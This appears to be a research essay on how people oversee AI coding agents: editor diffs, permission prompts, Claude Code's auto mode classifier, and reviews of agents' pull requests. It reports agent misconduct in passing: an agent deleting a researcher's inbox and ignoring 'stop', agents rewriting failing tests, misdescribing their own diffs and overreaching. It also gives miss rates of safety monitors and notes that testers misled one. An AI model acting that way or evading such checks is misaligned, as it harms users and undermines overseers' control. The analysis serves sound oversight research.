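VS Code now lists the files that the agent changed and highlights the edits, with removed lines in red and added lines in green. Each edit has Keep and Undo buttons, and other buttons keep or undo all the edits in one file or in every file at once. Visual Studio Code's *Reviewing and controlling agent changes* advises accepting everything "when you trust the output", without specifying whether the user has read it.

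According to Visual Studio Code's *Review and revert agent changes*, the agent's edits are already on disk when the user first sees them, although the tutorial just quoted describes them as unsaved. This lets the programmer run the changed program before deciding whether to keep the edits. Pressing Keep only removes the "pending" mark. Marking the files for the next commit has the same effect, even if the user never opened the diff. The list of pending edits leaves out anything the agent changed by running a command or a script. When the agent is Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's Codex, VS Code shows diffs without these Keep and Undo controls.

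The documentation for Cursor's 2025 interface suggested that users who liked most of a set of edits reject the unwanted lines and then click "Accept all". That click could therefore be the last step of a careful review, so even an exact count of clicks would not show how often people accept work unread.

Cursor 3, which users were discussing on the company's forum on 2 April 2026 (Henry, 2026), can keep an agent's edits without a click from the programmer. After the update, a pop-up offers to "Enable auto-keep". According to a reply in *Cursor no longer highlights modified files*, users who agree lose the review buttons, and the agent's edits stay in place unless someone removes them. Users can restore the buttons in the settings. With auto-keep on, a programmer who ignores an edit accepts it, whereas completions were rejected by default.

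Another part of Cursor 3, the Agents Window, lets users run several agents and review their work in one place. A reply in *Diff-iculty seeing what's changing* confirmed that, as of May 2026, it compared the files with the last commit and users could not accept or reject each message's edits separately. The amount to review therefore builds up over a session. One user, in *Bring back per-change Apply + inline diff review*, complained of a single button marked "Review +1181 -413" that covered an entire conversation. Reading only the added lines at 300 an hour would take almost four hours. The older controls remain in Cursor's ordinary editor, and in November 2026 a user on Cursor's forum complained that the "Keep all changes" bar would not go away.

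The display can also be incomplete. In February 2026, users reported in *Only some diffs are shown whhen agent makes changes* that Cursor was highlighting only the first of an agent's edits and applying the others without a diff. The line counts beside the files showed one or two changed lines when there were many more. A reply in *Cursor's Agent automatic apply changes to my files*, apparently from Cursor's staff, confirmed the fault and recommended checking with Git, the version-control software, after every run. The fault was still recurring in version 3.0.13 after several fixes, according to *Incomplete agent diffs*.

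Anyone who read everything on the screen during those weeks could have believed they had inspected the whole change. The people who complained presumably read diffs, since someone who keeps every change without reading it would hardly have noticed. Quite a few people complained (the main thread had 386 likes, according to a later reply), so some users do check each edit, but a forum can't show how common the habit is.

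Both tools make up for some of this with checkpoints, which are snapshots of the files that the user can restore. GitHub announced them for Copilot's chat in VS Code in August 2025. VS Code takes one before it processes each request, and Cursor takes one before the agent makes significant changes. Restoring a checkpoint in VS Code also removes the later part of the conversation, but it does not undo commands the agent has run or anything it did to an outside service.

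A checkpoint helps only after someone notices the mistake. If they notice it ten requests later, they must either discard the good work done since the checkpoint or fix the mistake by hand.

### An error between files

A reviewer of edits to several files has to check that the edits are consistent with one another and with the unchanged code. Suppose an online shop stores each customer's email address in a field called email, which four files use. The shop will soon store a second address for marketing, so the developer asks the tool to rename the field contact_email.

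| File | What it does with the field | Edit in the diff |
|---|---|---|
| customer.py | Defines it | email becomes contact_email |
| signup.py | Fills it in when a customer registers | email becomes contact_email |
| invoice.py | Sends invoices to it | email becomes contact_email |
| reminder.py | Sends reminders about unpaid invoices to it | None |

The developer opens the three changed files, reads every hunk (a block of neighbouring changed lines) and correctly finds nothing wrong. The error is in reminder.py, which is not in the diff because the tool did not change it. To find the error, the developer has to ask what else uses the field and search the project for its old name.

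The harm depends on the language and the tests. Some languages check every field name during the build, so the mistake would be found immediately. Python does not, so the program would fail when it next tried to send a reminder. If reminder.py treats a missing field as a customer who gave no address, the shop stops sending reminders and no error appears.

In the original Copilot Edits, a user could have caused this error by leaving reminder.py out of the working set. A current agent would rarely miss a simple rename, since it can search the project and run the tests. Some mismatches between files are harder to search for. If invoice.py starts recording amounts in pence while a sales report in another file still treats them as pounds, the field name stays the same and each file looks correct by itself.

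The number of possible disagreements between files also grows faster than the number of files. A change to n files has n(n − 1)/2 pairs of files, which is 6 for four files and 45 for ten. Most pairs are unrelated, but the reviewer needs to know the program well enough to tell which ones are related. Oversight of this kind of error could therefore weaken faster than the unit of approval grows, even if reading time kept pace with the number of lines.

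Accepting only some of the hunks can introduce errors. In one example, the VS Code tutorial advises the user to keep an agent's nine correct changes to a file and undo the tenth, incorrect one. That works if the tenth change is independent of the others. In the shop, undoing only the edit to invoice.py would stop the invoices. Undoing some of the edits leaves a combination that neither the user nor the agent has run, so the user needs to run the tests again.

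Completions are no safer for a rename, because a programmer who changes one place at a time can forget reminder.py just as easily. The multi-file tool at least gathers its edits in one list.

Running the program can reveal errors that are hard to see in the diff. Nikolic, a product manager at Microsoft, describes a colleague with no experience of the programming language Swift who built a Mac app with Copilot Edits. After each round of edits, the colleague ran the app and told Copilot what did not work. Someone new to Swift could hardly have judged the diffs, so accepting them probably meant little more than agreeing to try the result. This is a sensible way to make a small app, but it only tests the parts that somebody tries. Few people trying out the shop would wait long enough to see what happens when an invoice goes unpaid.

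### Chen and colleagues' comparison of Copilot with an agent

In April and May 2025, Chen and colleagues compared Copilot with OpenHands, an open-source coding agent. They recruited 20 students who used Copilot at least once a week and had never used a coding agent, though most had several years of professional programming experience. Each participant worked for 40 minutes with each tool, in random order, on the same type of task. Some gathered and analysed data from the web, while others added a feature or fixed a bug in an existing project. OpenHands had failed the original versions of these tasks when it worked alone. Three of the four researchers work for the company that makes OpenHands.

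Participants completed 60% of the tasks correctly with the agent and 25% with Copilot, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.02). When they succeeded, they spent an average of 12.5 minutes of their own time with the agent and 25.1 minutes with Copilot. But the researchers timed Copilot users from start to finish, while for the agent they counted only the time between its last action and its response to the user's next message. Adding the agent's working time brings the total to 27.9 minutes, so the agent saves time only for someone who has something else to do while it works. The averages also come from few people, since the percentages correspond to five successes with Copilot and twelve with the agent if each participant did one task with each tool.

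When asked to compare the two tools, 55% of participants said they understood Copilot's output better. The average answer was 2.45 on a scale from 1 (strongly favouring Copilot) to 5 (strongly favouring OpenHands). That difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.07), so it is weak evidence that agents' work is harder to understand. Participants also reported only how well they felt they understood the code, and Chen and colleagues did not test whether they could explain it or find a fault in it.

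One participant asked the agent whether it had deleted most of the functions in a file, and why. Another had not expected ten new files of more than 1,000 lines each. With Copilot, participants always ran the code themselves, and one said that the code's errors helped them understand what had changed. With OpenHands, they tended to ask the agent to run the code and then explain the changes, including which folder they were in, so part of their checking relied on the agent's own account of its work.

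The study also gives a rough idea of how long people spend on a larger unit, though the 12.5 minutes include writing the next instruction as well as inspecting the agent's work. Chen and colleagues suspect that participants spent most of that time understanding what the agent had done, and that checking an agent's work may take more effort than checking completions. Without the number of lines each participant accepted, we can't work out from the time what share of the code they inspected. The study also doesn't quite compare completions with multi-file edits, because participants mostly had Copilot write code through its chat panel and rarely used completions.

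## Claude Code sessions: from approving each action to letting the agent run

In an editor, the user decides whether to keep code that the tool has already written. Claude Code, a coding agent that Anthropic released in February 2025, originally asked the user before it wrote anything. The unit of approval was a single action, smaller than the sets of edits in Cursor and Copilot. Users then began to allow whole classes of action in advance, and in 2026 Anthropic had a second model make most of the remaining decisions.

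### The agent loop and the permission prompt

A coding agent's loop starts when the user types a request. The model chooses an action, such as searching the project for a word. A program on the user's computer performs the action and sends the result back to the model, which chooses the next one. The loop ends when the model replies without choosing another action. A permission prompt pauses the loop before the program performs a chosen action. The user can allow the action, refuse it or tell the agent to do something else.

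In the earlier online shop example, a developer wants to rename the field email to contact_email. An agent might search for the old name, edit the four files that use it, run the tests, fix a test that still has the old name and run the tests again. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains that, by default, Claude Code asked before every file write and every shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system). The developer would answer at least seven prompts, five for edits and two for test runs. Each is easy to judge alone, but the developer could approve them all without checking whether the rename is complete.

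Approving actions also covers risks that code review misses. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) points out that a command can delete data, and reading a file can expose secrets, without leaving a trace in the finished code. But the text of a command may reveal little about what it does. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever is in that file. The command is one line, about the smallest unit a person could approve, yet it could do more damage than a 600-line diff that a colleague has yet to review. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), agents usually show a diff when they ask to edit a file, but mostly show only the command when they ask to run one.

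### Permission modes in Claude Code, Codex and Devin

Claude Code users can choose how often the agent asks. The current choices, from Anthropic's *permission modes*, are roughly these:

| Mode | What runs without asking the user | What the user decides |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Mostly reading and searching | Most edits, commands and network requests, one at a time |
| acceptEdits | Also edits and simple file commands in the project folder | Other commands |
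| plan | Research, but no edits to the source code | Whether the agent should carry out its written plan |
| auto | Routine actions, and others that a second model allows | A few actions that still need a prompt |
| dontAsk | Actions that need no approval or that the user approved in advance; the rest fail | The list of allowed actions, beforehand |
| bypassPermissions | Nearly everything, without safety checks | The request itself |

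Users can also write rules that apply on top of most modes. A narrow rule might allow one test command. A rule that allows every command starting with `python` is far broader, because the agent can write a Python program to do almost anything and then run it. By writing one such rule, a user may approve thousands of later actions without ever seeing them.

Whether OpenAI's Codex asks for approval depends on where an action takes effect. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes a sandbox, a set of limits the operating system enforces on what the agent can reach. In the usual preset, Codex edits files and runs commands in the project folder without asking, but requests approval to edit files elsewhere or use the network. The shop's developer might see no prompts during the rename, and would have to catch any mistake through the diff or the tests. Devin, Cognition's coding agent, has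 the user approve a plan instead of each step, much as Claude Code does in plan mode.

### Whether a high approval rate means fatigue

In 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. The company took this as a sign of approval fatigue, in which people who repeatedly click "approve" stop paying close attention. By August, it had put the figure at 97% in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*.

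The approval rate by itself is weak evidence that people aren't reading the requests. If nearly all requests are harmless, a careful reader will also approve nearly all of them. Anthropic acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. OpenAI has since built an automatic reviewer for Codex. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that it approves about 99% of the requests that reach it. Software doesn't get tired, so a rate that high is compatible with a proper check.

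Anthropic also compares prompts with plans and reports that users reject 39% of plans. This suggests that people engage more when they have something substantial to judge. But a plan is a draft, and the button for rejecting it is labeled "No, keep planning", so many rejections may only be requests for changes.

An experiment gives stronger evidence. Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Auto mode, the classifier-based system that Anthropic was testing, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Auto mode missed only six of the commands that testers refused, so requiring approval from both would have raised the share blocked by less than one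 percentage point.

The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue could explain the drop, but the people who got through 50 prompts may have been the fastest clickers from the start. Even early on, before they had much chance to tire, testers let most dangerous commands through, perhaps because they weren't reading the prompts or didn't recognise the danger. They also had nothing of their own at risk, because they were working in a test environment. The experiment is good evidence that a prompt can fail badly as a safeguard, but the 13.6% figure may not apply to a developer working on a company's live database.

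An independent experiment had quite different results. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, such as sending messages and spending money. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Based on Yan's figures, people who decided on every action blocked roughly 60% of this overreach, and an automated reviewer blocked about 54%. A third group, who set standing rules for four kinds of consequence, saw about 11 prompts instead of 18 but blocked only about 40%. They had mostly chosen to be asked each time, and then approved the overreach when asked. If the number of prompts had worn people down, this group should have blocked more overreach than those who decided on every action, though the groups' interfaces also differed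 in other ways. Eighteen everyday actions are also a much lighter load than a working day with a coding agent.

Developers' own accounts suggest that they check some permission requests more closely than others. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully. A third said they skim them, and the same share said they had become less careful over time. But 76.6% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the purpose of working faster.

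Many users had already stopped answering prompts one by one. By June 2026, about half of active users of Claude Code's terminal version had written a rule to pre-approve shell commands, and many of these rules were broad enough to let the agent run any program. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypassPermissions mode. Trębacz and colleagues found the same habit inside OpenAI, where a sizable minority of users allowed every command starting with python. Without an automatic check, these users' commands would often have run with no check at all.

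### How a classifier replaced most prompts

Anthropic released auto mode publicly in March 2026. Routine actions, such as reading files and editing the project, go ahead without review. Before most other actions run, a separate classifier model checks whether they are dangerous and whether the user has authorised them. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After repeated blocks, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

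A classifier can make two kinds of error, blocking a harmless action or allowing a dangerous one. Anthropic's version combines a quick, cautious check with slower reasoning about anything that the quick check flags. The company published these error rates at launch:

| Test set | Error measured | Quick check alone | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions from Anthropic staff's sessions | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
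| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | Dangerous actions allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out | Dangerous actions allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The slower reasoning removes most false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. Anthropic calls the 17% "the honest number", but it represents only about nine of 52 actions. Because of sampling error alone, the true rate could be anywhere between about 9% and 30%. The sample also leaves out mistakes that nobody noticed, because it includes only actions that an employee had refused or that someone had flagged afterwards.

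In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. A user asked to approve that command would know whether they had meant to allow it, if they read it. Anthropic therefore described auto mode as an improvement for people who had been skipping permission prompts, but arguably a step backwards for those who carefully approved every action. It still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

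By August Anthropic had gone further, claiming that auto mode matched or outperformed manual review on every measure it had tested. In one test, a model graded real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged. It found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. These figures cover only flagged sessions, and users chose their own modes, so people doing riskier work might have kept manual approval on. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested the classifier with deliberately hostile actions. The classifier missed 12% of them before Anthropic strengthened it and 7% afterward.

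OpenAI's figures show roughly how much reviewing such a system removes. In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions inside the company, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and needed no approval. In manual mode, each of the other 720 would have interrupted the user, and answering them at ten seconds each would take two hours. The automatic reviewer approved 713 and refused seven. The agent found another way forward in four of those seven cases, leaving three for the user. In tests with artificial cases, the reviewer caught 90.3% of the actions that went too far. Trębacz and colleagues warn that testers had managed to mislead the reviewer, and that it never sees what the agent does inside the sandbox.

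In Willison's (2026) interview *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*, Cat Wu of Anthropic said that when Claude Code was new, Wu read every permission prompt "extremely carefully" and often refused. By July 2026, Wu said, almost everyone at the company used auto mode. In August 2026, Anthropic began making auto mode the default on its individual and team plans, and newer versions of Claude Code start interactive sessions in it on every plan. Claude Code still has a screen for approving individual edits, partly because new users like it.

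### What changes as users gain experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) tracks how people supervised Claude Code before auto mode was public. Its figures on experience cover all interactive use by people who signed up after 19 September 2025. Full auto-approval means the agent runs for a whole session without manual approval. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes, stops with a question or the user interrupts it.

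| Measure | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full auto-approval | About 20%, among users with fewer than 50 sessions | Over 40%, by 750 sessions |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5%, at around 10 sessions | About 9% |

Anthropic concludes that experienced users change how they oversee the agent, letting it work and stepping in when something goes wrong instead of approving each action beforehand. A less favourable reading is that many users stop overseeing once they tire of the prompts, and interrupt when the agent is slow or doing the wrong job. Both could be true of different people. The study reports auto-approval by session and interruptions by turn, but it doesn't show whether users interrupt more often in sessions where they have turned prompts off.

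It is also unclear how much individual users changed their behavior. To reach 750 sessions in the roughly five months between September and the study's publication, a user would have needed about five sessions a day. Such heavy users may have preferred auto-approval from the start. Manual approval was the default, so some of the increase may just reflect people discovering the auto-approval setting.

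Whether the extra interruptions make up for the lost prompts depends partly on how many prompts a turn would have had. Suppose users refuse 3% of prompts. A turn with three prompts then has about a 9% chance of at least one refusal, and a turn with ten has a 26% chance. Moving a fifth of all turns to full auto-approval would eliminate refusals in about 2% of turns if each had three prompts, or 5% if each had ten. Interruptions rose by four percentage points, so on these assumptions experienced users stop the agent more often overall when turns are short and less often when they are long. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

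Surveys give some support to both readings. Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 57% said they watch the agent's output and intervene when necessary. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 69.2% said they interrupt, redirect or stop agents. It therefore seems unlikely that most users have stopped overseeing agents altogether.

Wu and colleagues also found no sign that developers who gave agents more freedom compensated with other precautions. They compared freedom in 11 kinds of work with approval habits for seven kinds of action. In 48 of the 77 combinations, developers who gave agents more freedom also approved actions without close review more often. More freedom was not associated with more use of safeguards. Developers who reviewed code carefully were not significantly more careful about approving actions. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the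 generated code, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others. The survey relies on volunteers describing their own habits, but it is evidence against assuming that people who give up approval prompts put the same effort into watching the agent.

### What interruptions can and cannot catch

Users seem to interrupt agents mostly to get the task done. Anthropic had Claude sort a sample of 500,000 interruptions by apparent cause. In 32%, the user was supplying missing technical context or corrections, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In others, the user had enough help to continue alone or had changed the requirements. Similarly, 65% of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey said they intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction, and only 34% because it was about to run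 a risky or destructive command. In a typical case from *SWE-chat* (2026), a user asked for a README update, the agent began running installation commands, and the user stopped it and repeated the request.

A rising interruption rate doesn't show that users catch the errors that matter, because the logs lack an independent count of those errors. If users interrupt 9% of turns, they could be catching nearly every serious mistake or hardly any. The rate also depends on how often the agent makes mistakes. Among Anthropic staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Staff may have intervened less because Claude made fewer mistakes.

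Collecting more sessions would not solve this. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) analyses 20,574 real sessions but can identify only the problems that developers visibly corrected. It misses those they quietly worked around and would also miss any they never noticed. To measure oversight, researchers would need to find the serious errors another way and then check how many the user had stopped in time. Session logs would also miss later corrections, such as those made when someone reads the diff before merging.

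Refusing an action at a prompt prevents it, but an interruption may come after the damage is done. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from the researcher's real inbox anyway, and kept going when told to stop.

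## Background coding agents: accepting a whole pull request

A developer who watches Claude Code work can stop it partway. With a background agent, the developer usually hands over a task, does something else and comes back to a finished pull request. Cognition announced Devin in March 2024. In May 2025 OpenAI released a cloud version of Codex, GitHub released a coding agent for Copilot (now called Copilot cloud agent), and Google opened a public beta of its agent, Jules. Cursor made its background agent available to all users in June. In February 2026 GitHub began letting some paying customers assign work to Claude and Codex on its site.

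### From an issue to a pull request

Suppose the online shop from the earlier example wants to send a second reminder when an invoice is still unpaid after 14 days. Someone describes this in an issue (an entry in the project's list of bugs and requests) and assigns it to Copilot, as they might to a colleague. According to GitHub, Copilot adds an eyes emoji to the issue and soon opens a draft pull request.

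According to GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent*, the agent gets a temporary machine in the cloud, where it can search the code, edit files and run tests. It pushes its commits to a branch, a separate line of development that leaves the main code unchanged, and writes the commit messages and the pull request description. A session lasts at most 59 minutes. Each task leads to one pull request in one repository, which holds a project's code and history. When the agent finishes, it requests a review from the person who assigned the task.

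The reviewer can merge the pull request, close it, or send it back by mentioning @copilot in a comment. In August 2025, GitHub announced that the agent would respond only to comments that mention it and come from someone with write access to the repository (*Copilot coding agent*, 2025). Reviewers could then discuss the code without the agent treating their remarks as instructions.

Users can also supervise the agent more closely than this. On GitHub's website, they can have it research the problem, write a plan and revise its code before it opens a pull request, and can send it new instructions while it works. A team that wants less supervision can have the agent start on a schedule, or whenever somebody opens an issue, so a pull request may arrive that nobody asked for individually.

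The other agents differ mainly in how they receive tasks and whose account opens the pull request. Devin takes tasks through a website or the workplace chat program Slack and can also choose tasks itself, according to *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), while developers start Codex and Cursor directly. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* notes that Copilot, Devin and Jules open pull requests from their own accounts. Codex opens them under the developer's account, and Cursor usually does too.

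### Whether the requester can approve the result

The person who assigned a task to Copilot may approve the resulting pull request, but GitHub does not count that approval towards the number a repository requires. Another reviewer must approve before the change can merge, according to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*. During the agent's preview in 2025, GitHub did not let the requester approve at all in a repository with required approvals, so someone else had to approve then too.

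This protection works only if the repository requires approvals. If it doesn't, a developer with permission to merge can assign an issue to the agent, glance at the result and merge it alone. GitHub tells companies that the agent's built-in protections are not sufficient and advises them to require independent review, meaning review by someone who neither wrote the change nor asked an agent to write it. However, GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) describes a setting, off by default, that lets an approval from Copilot's own reviewer, instead of a second human, count towards the required number.

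When a Codex pull request carries the developer's name, GitHub treats the developer as its author, and authors cannot approve their own pull requests.

### What the reviewer sees

The pull request page shows the final diff, the agent's description and the results of automated checks. For Copilot's pull requests, some results may be missing at first because, by default, the repository's own automated workflows don't run until someone clicks "Approve and run workflows". GitHub requires this approval because the workflows can have access to passwords and other secrets that altered code might expose, and it advises people to inspect the changes before clicking. The reviewer therefore has to judge whether the code is safe to run before seeing the results of those workflows.

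The diff also doesn't show how the agent arrived at the code. Suppose the agent first recorded the date of the second reminder in the customer's file, then moved it to the invoice after a test failed. The final diff contains only the second version. It also doesn't show whether the agent edited a test before or after that test failed. This could matter, because a test that the agent rewrote to fit its code is weaker evidence that the code works than one the code passed unchanged. A developer following the session in a terminal could have seen the agent rewrite the test.

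Much of this information is still available in the session log. GitHub's *Managing agent sessions* says that the log shows the agent's reasoning and the tools it used, and that anyone with access to the repository can see Copilot's cloud sessions by default. Since March 2026, each of the agent's commits has included a link to its session log, according to GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (2026). The reviewer still has to choose to open the log, which may be much longer than the diff after an hour's work.

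A reviewer confused by a colleague's code can ask the colleague about it. When an agent writes the code, the person who wrote the shop's issue can explain why customers should get a second reminder, but not why the agent calculated the dates as it did. GitHub's *Copilot Chat now sees your agent sessions* (2026) describes a partial substitute, a chat tool that reads the agent's log and answers questions about what the agent changed, what it tested and why. The answers are a model's interpretation of the log, so the reviewer needs to check important ones against the code. The agent's own description of its changes needs checking too. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) cites a study by Gong and colleagues in which agents occasionally misdescribed their own diffs.

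### The AIDev dataset

Much of the research on agents' pull requests uses AIDev, a dataset that Li, Zhang and Hassan introduced in 2025. It contains 932,791 GitHub pull requests by five agents. Most of the studies below use all or part of a curated subset with fuller records of reviews, comments and code changes. The subset contains 33,596 pull requests from 2,807 repositories with more than 100 stars, which GitHub users give to projects to bookmark them or show they like them.

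The agents' results vary widely in Siddiq and colleagues' figures. The last two columns exclude security-related pull requests, which make up about 4% of the subset.

| Agent | Pull requests in the subset | Share of closed pull requests that merged | Median time until closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 21,799 | 85.8% | About 1 minute |
| Cursor | 1,541 | 74.5% | 53 minutes |
| Claude Code | 459 | 73.6% | 1.7 hours |
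| Devin | 4,827 | 55.8% | 7.7 hours |
| Copilot | 4,970 | 55.5% | 12.9 hours |

Codex wrote almost two-thirds of the subset, so an average over all agents mostly describes Codex. Half of the pull requests come from 22 repositories, and 8,913 come from a single repository. Most date from April to July 2025, so they show how people dealt with agents much weaker than those available at the end of 2026.

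Nachuma and Zibran (2026) point out in *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* that AIDev also does not separate pull requests that an agent submitted autonomously from those that a person had it submit. Some of the Claude Code and Cursor changes probably came from sessions that a developer supervised from start to finish, rather than from background work.

This makes Codex's one-minute median hard to interpret. A minute is too short to read much code, but a developer who started the task may have inspected the code before opening the pull request, in which case the time on GitHub leaves out most of the inspection. It's also possible that nobody inspected the code.

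### Why people merge or reject agents' work

A pull request can be rejected without a reviewer having found a fault in it. In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) started with 9,799 closed agent pull requests that they classed as human-reviewed, all from repositories with at least 500 stars. Developers had merged 63% of them. The team then read 353 of the rejected pull requests and 364 of the merged ones to find out why each had been rejected or merged.

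Of the rejected cases, 35.7% showed clear evidence of a technical failure, such as a failing test or a reviewer's comment that the change did not work. Another 31.2% were closed for workflow reasons, such as being duplicates or going stale. The remaining 33.1% had no visible explanation. If the sample is typical, about 13% of all 9,799 pull requests were rejected with a technical failure on record. Automated checks caught some of these failures, so people reading the code found problems in fewer than 13% of pull requests, unless many of the unexplained rejections were also due to technical failures.

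Among the merged pull requests, 79.1% showed no sign that a reviewer had asked for a revision or added a commit. The agent revised its work after feedback in 7.7%, and a reviewer changed the code directly in another 7.7%. Reviewers took part in one of these ways in 29 of 49 merged Copilot pull requests but only one of 167 from Codex. Their feedback and changes mostly concerned missing tests, check configuration or project conventions, and rarely the code's main function.

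As with human-written code, a lack of visible corrections doesn't mean nobody read the changes. But the term "human-reviewed" may overstate how much review took place. Peralta and colleagues filtered out only 1,249 of 11,048 pull requests (11.3%) for lacking human comments, whereas another study, cited by Takerngsaksiri and colleagues, found no recorded human review for 61.4% of agent pull requests.

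Nachuma and Zibran found much more discussion when they read 60 pull requests. In all 30 of the merged ones, a reviewer had given specific feedback and the agent had revised its work until the reviewer was satisfied. But they had chosen some of the 60 deliberately, so their sample gives little evidence of how common this is. It is more useful for showing what reviewers object to when they do engage. Of the 30 rejected pull requests, ten failed because of disagreements about design, seven because the solution was incomplete, and only two because the code was incorrect or did not pass its checks. Automated checks would probably not have found most of the design problems.

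In the same study's curated subset, larger changes were less likely to merge, even after the researchers controlled for which agent wrote the change and whether anyone had reviewed it. Reviewers evidently don't accept large changes more readily than small ones. But the lower merge rate isn't evidence that they read large changes more closely, because someone faced with 2,000 unfamiliar lines may close the pull request to avoid reading them. Pull requests with at least one review were much more likely to merge, but this could be because reviewers spend their time on those that look promising.

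### Changes that affect security

Reviewers have good reason to be careful with security, since a flaw can pass every test and still let an attacker in. Siddiq and colleagues searched the curated subset for words such as "password" and "vulnerability", then checked 2,598 matches by hand and confirmed that 1,293 pull requests were about security. Of those that had closed, 61.5% merged, compared with 77.3% of agents' other pull requests. For human authors in the same repositories, the rates were 79.2% for security and 83.5% for other pull requests. The researchers conclude that reviewers are particularly wary of security-related changes made by agents.

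Much of the difference, however, probably reflects which agents wrote the changes. Only 1.3% of Codex's pull requests were about security, compared with 10% of Copilot's, and people merged Codex's pull requests far more often, whatever the topic. If people had merged each agent's security changes as often as its other changes, the overall merge rate for security changes would have been only about four percentage points higher. That is much smaller than the published gap of almost 16 points and about the same as the gap for human authors.

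Siddiq and colleagues suggest size as an explanation for the gap, because the gap disappears among pull requests with short or medium-length descriptions. But description length is a poor measure of a change's size. The median description of a security change was 42 words for Codex and 336 for Copilot, so grouping pull requests by description length also partly groups them by agent.

The evidence on time is more consistent, with security changes taking longer to close for every agent. Devin's took a median of 23.8 hours, compared with 7.7 hours for its other work, and Codex's took about four minutes, compared with one. Some of that is waiting time, and security changes also tended to be larger, but the pattern fits the idea that reviewers take more care when a mistake could be serious.

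### Fixes after the merge

Takerngsaksiri and colleagues studied what happened after agents' pull requests were merged. In repositories with at least 500 stars, they searched the 30 days after each merge for a merged fix to at least one of the same files. They then used a language model to classify whether each fix repaired the original change or only involved the same file. In a sample that one of the researchers checked by hand, 90% of the repairs the model identified were genuine.

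Of 4,505 merged agent pull requests, 4.5% needed a repair within 30 days. To compare agents with people, the researchers limited both groups to the same period and found repair rates of 3.7% for agents and 2.3% for people. Within the same repositories, the odds of a repair were 1.62 times as high for agents (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). Agents' work therefore probably needed more fixing, but how much more is uncertain. The comparison does not adjust for the kind of task, and the rates exclude later repairs, repairs made entirely in other files and undetected faults.

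The agent that did the original work opened 69.6% of the repairs to agents' work, people opened 27.4%, and other agents or bots opened the rest. People opened 38.4% of the repairs to Codex's work. Whoever submitted a repair may not have been the one who noticed the problem. For example, a customer might report that the shop's second reminder went out too early, and a developer might then assign the report to the agent.

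Across all repositories, pull requests that later needed a repair had spent slightly less time under review than those that didn't. Within the same repository, however, review time made no significant difference, and pull requests with more review activity were more likely to need a repair, perhaps because reviewers have more to say about difficult changes. The clearest warning sign was the number of commits, which the final diff doesn't show. After adjusting for the number of files, a pull request with ten times as many commits as another in the same repository had 6.1 times the odds of needing a repair.

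### What the reviewer must know beyond the diff

*Reviewing Beyond the Change*, from October 2026, measures how often reviewers refer to existing code outside the change. The study covers 92,042 comments that people left on particular lines of agents' pull requests in 2,034 repositories. A program checked whether each comment named an existing function, file or folder that the pull request had not changed. In one case, an agent had edited a single file, and the reviewer's entire comment was an instruction to use `rootedParentOf`, a function that was already in another file.

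The program found references like this in 6.5% of the comments. It missed many others, and its measured error rates suggest the true share is closer to 10%. Few of the matches it found were coincidental, since the same names matched something in an unrelated repository of similar size for only about 1% of comments.

References to existing code were more common in larger repositories, with the odds rising by 35% for each tenfold increase in the number of code files (95% interval 15% to 59%). Most of the increase seems to occur between small repositories and those with 300 to 3,000 code files, and the estimates for larger ones are too imprecise to show whether it continues. A simpler analysis that corrected for the program's errors gave a less certain result, compatible with no increase.

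Comments on human pull requests showed a similar pattern, so the study gives little reason to think that agents in particular overlook more existing code as a project grows. Larger projects may simply have more code for reviewers to mention.

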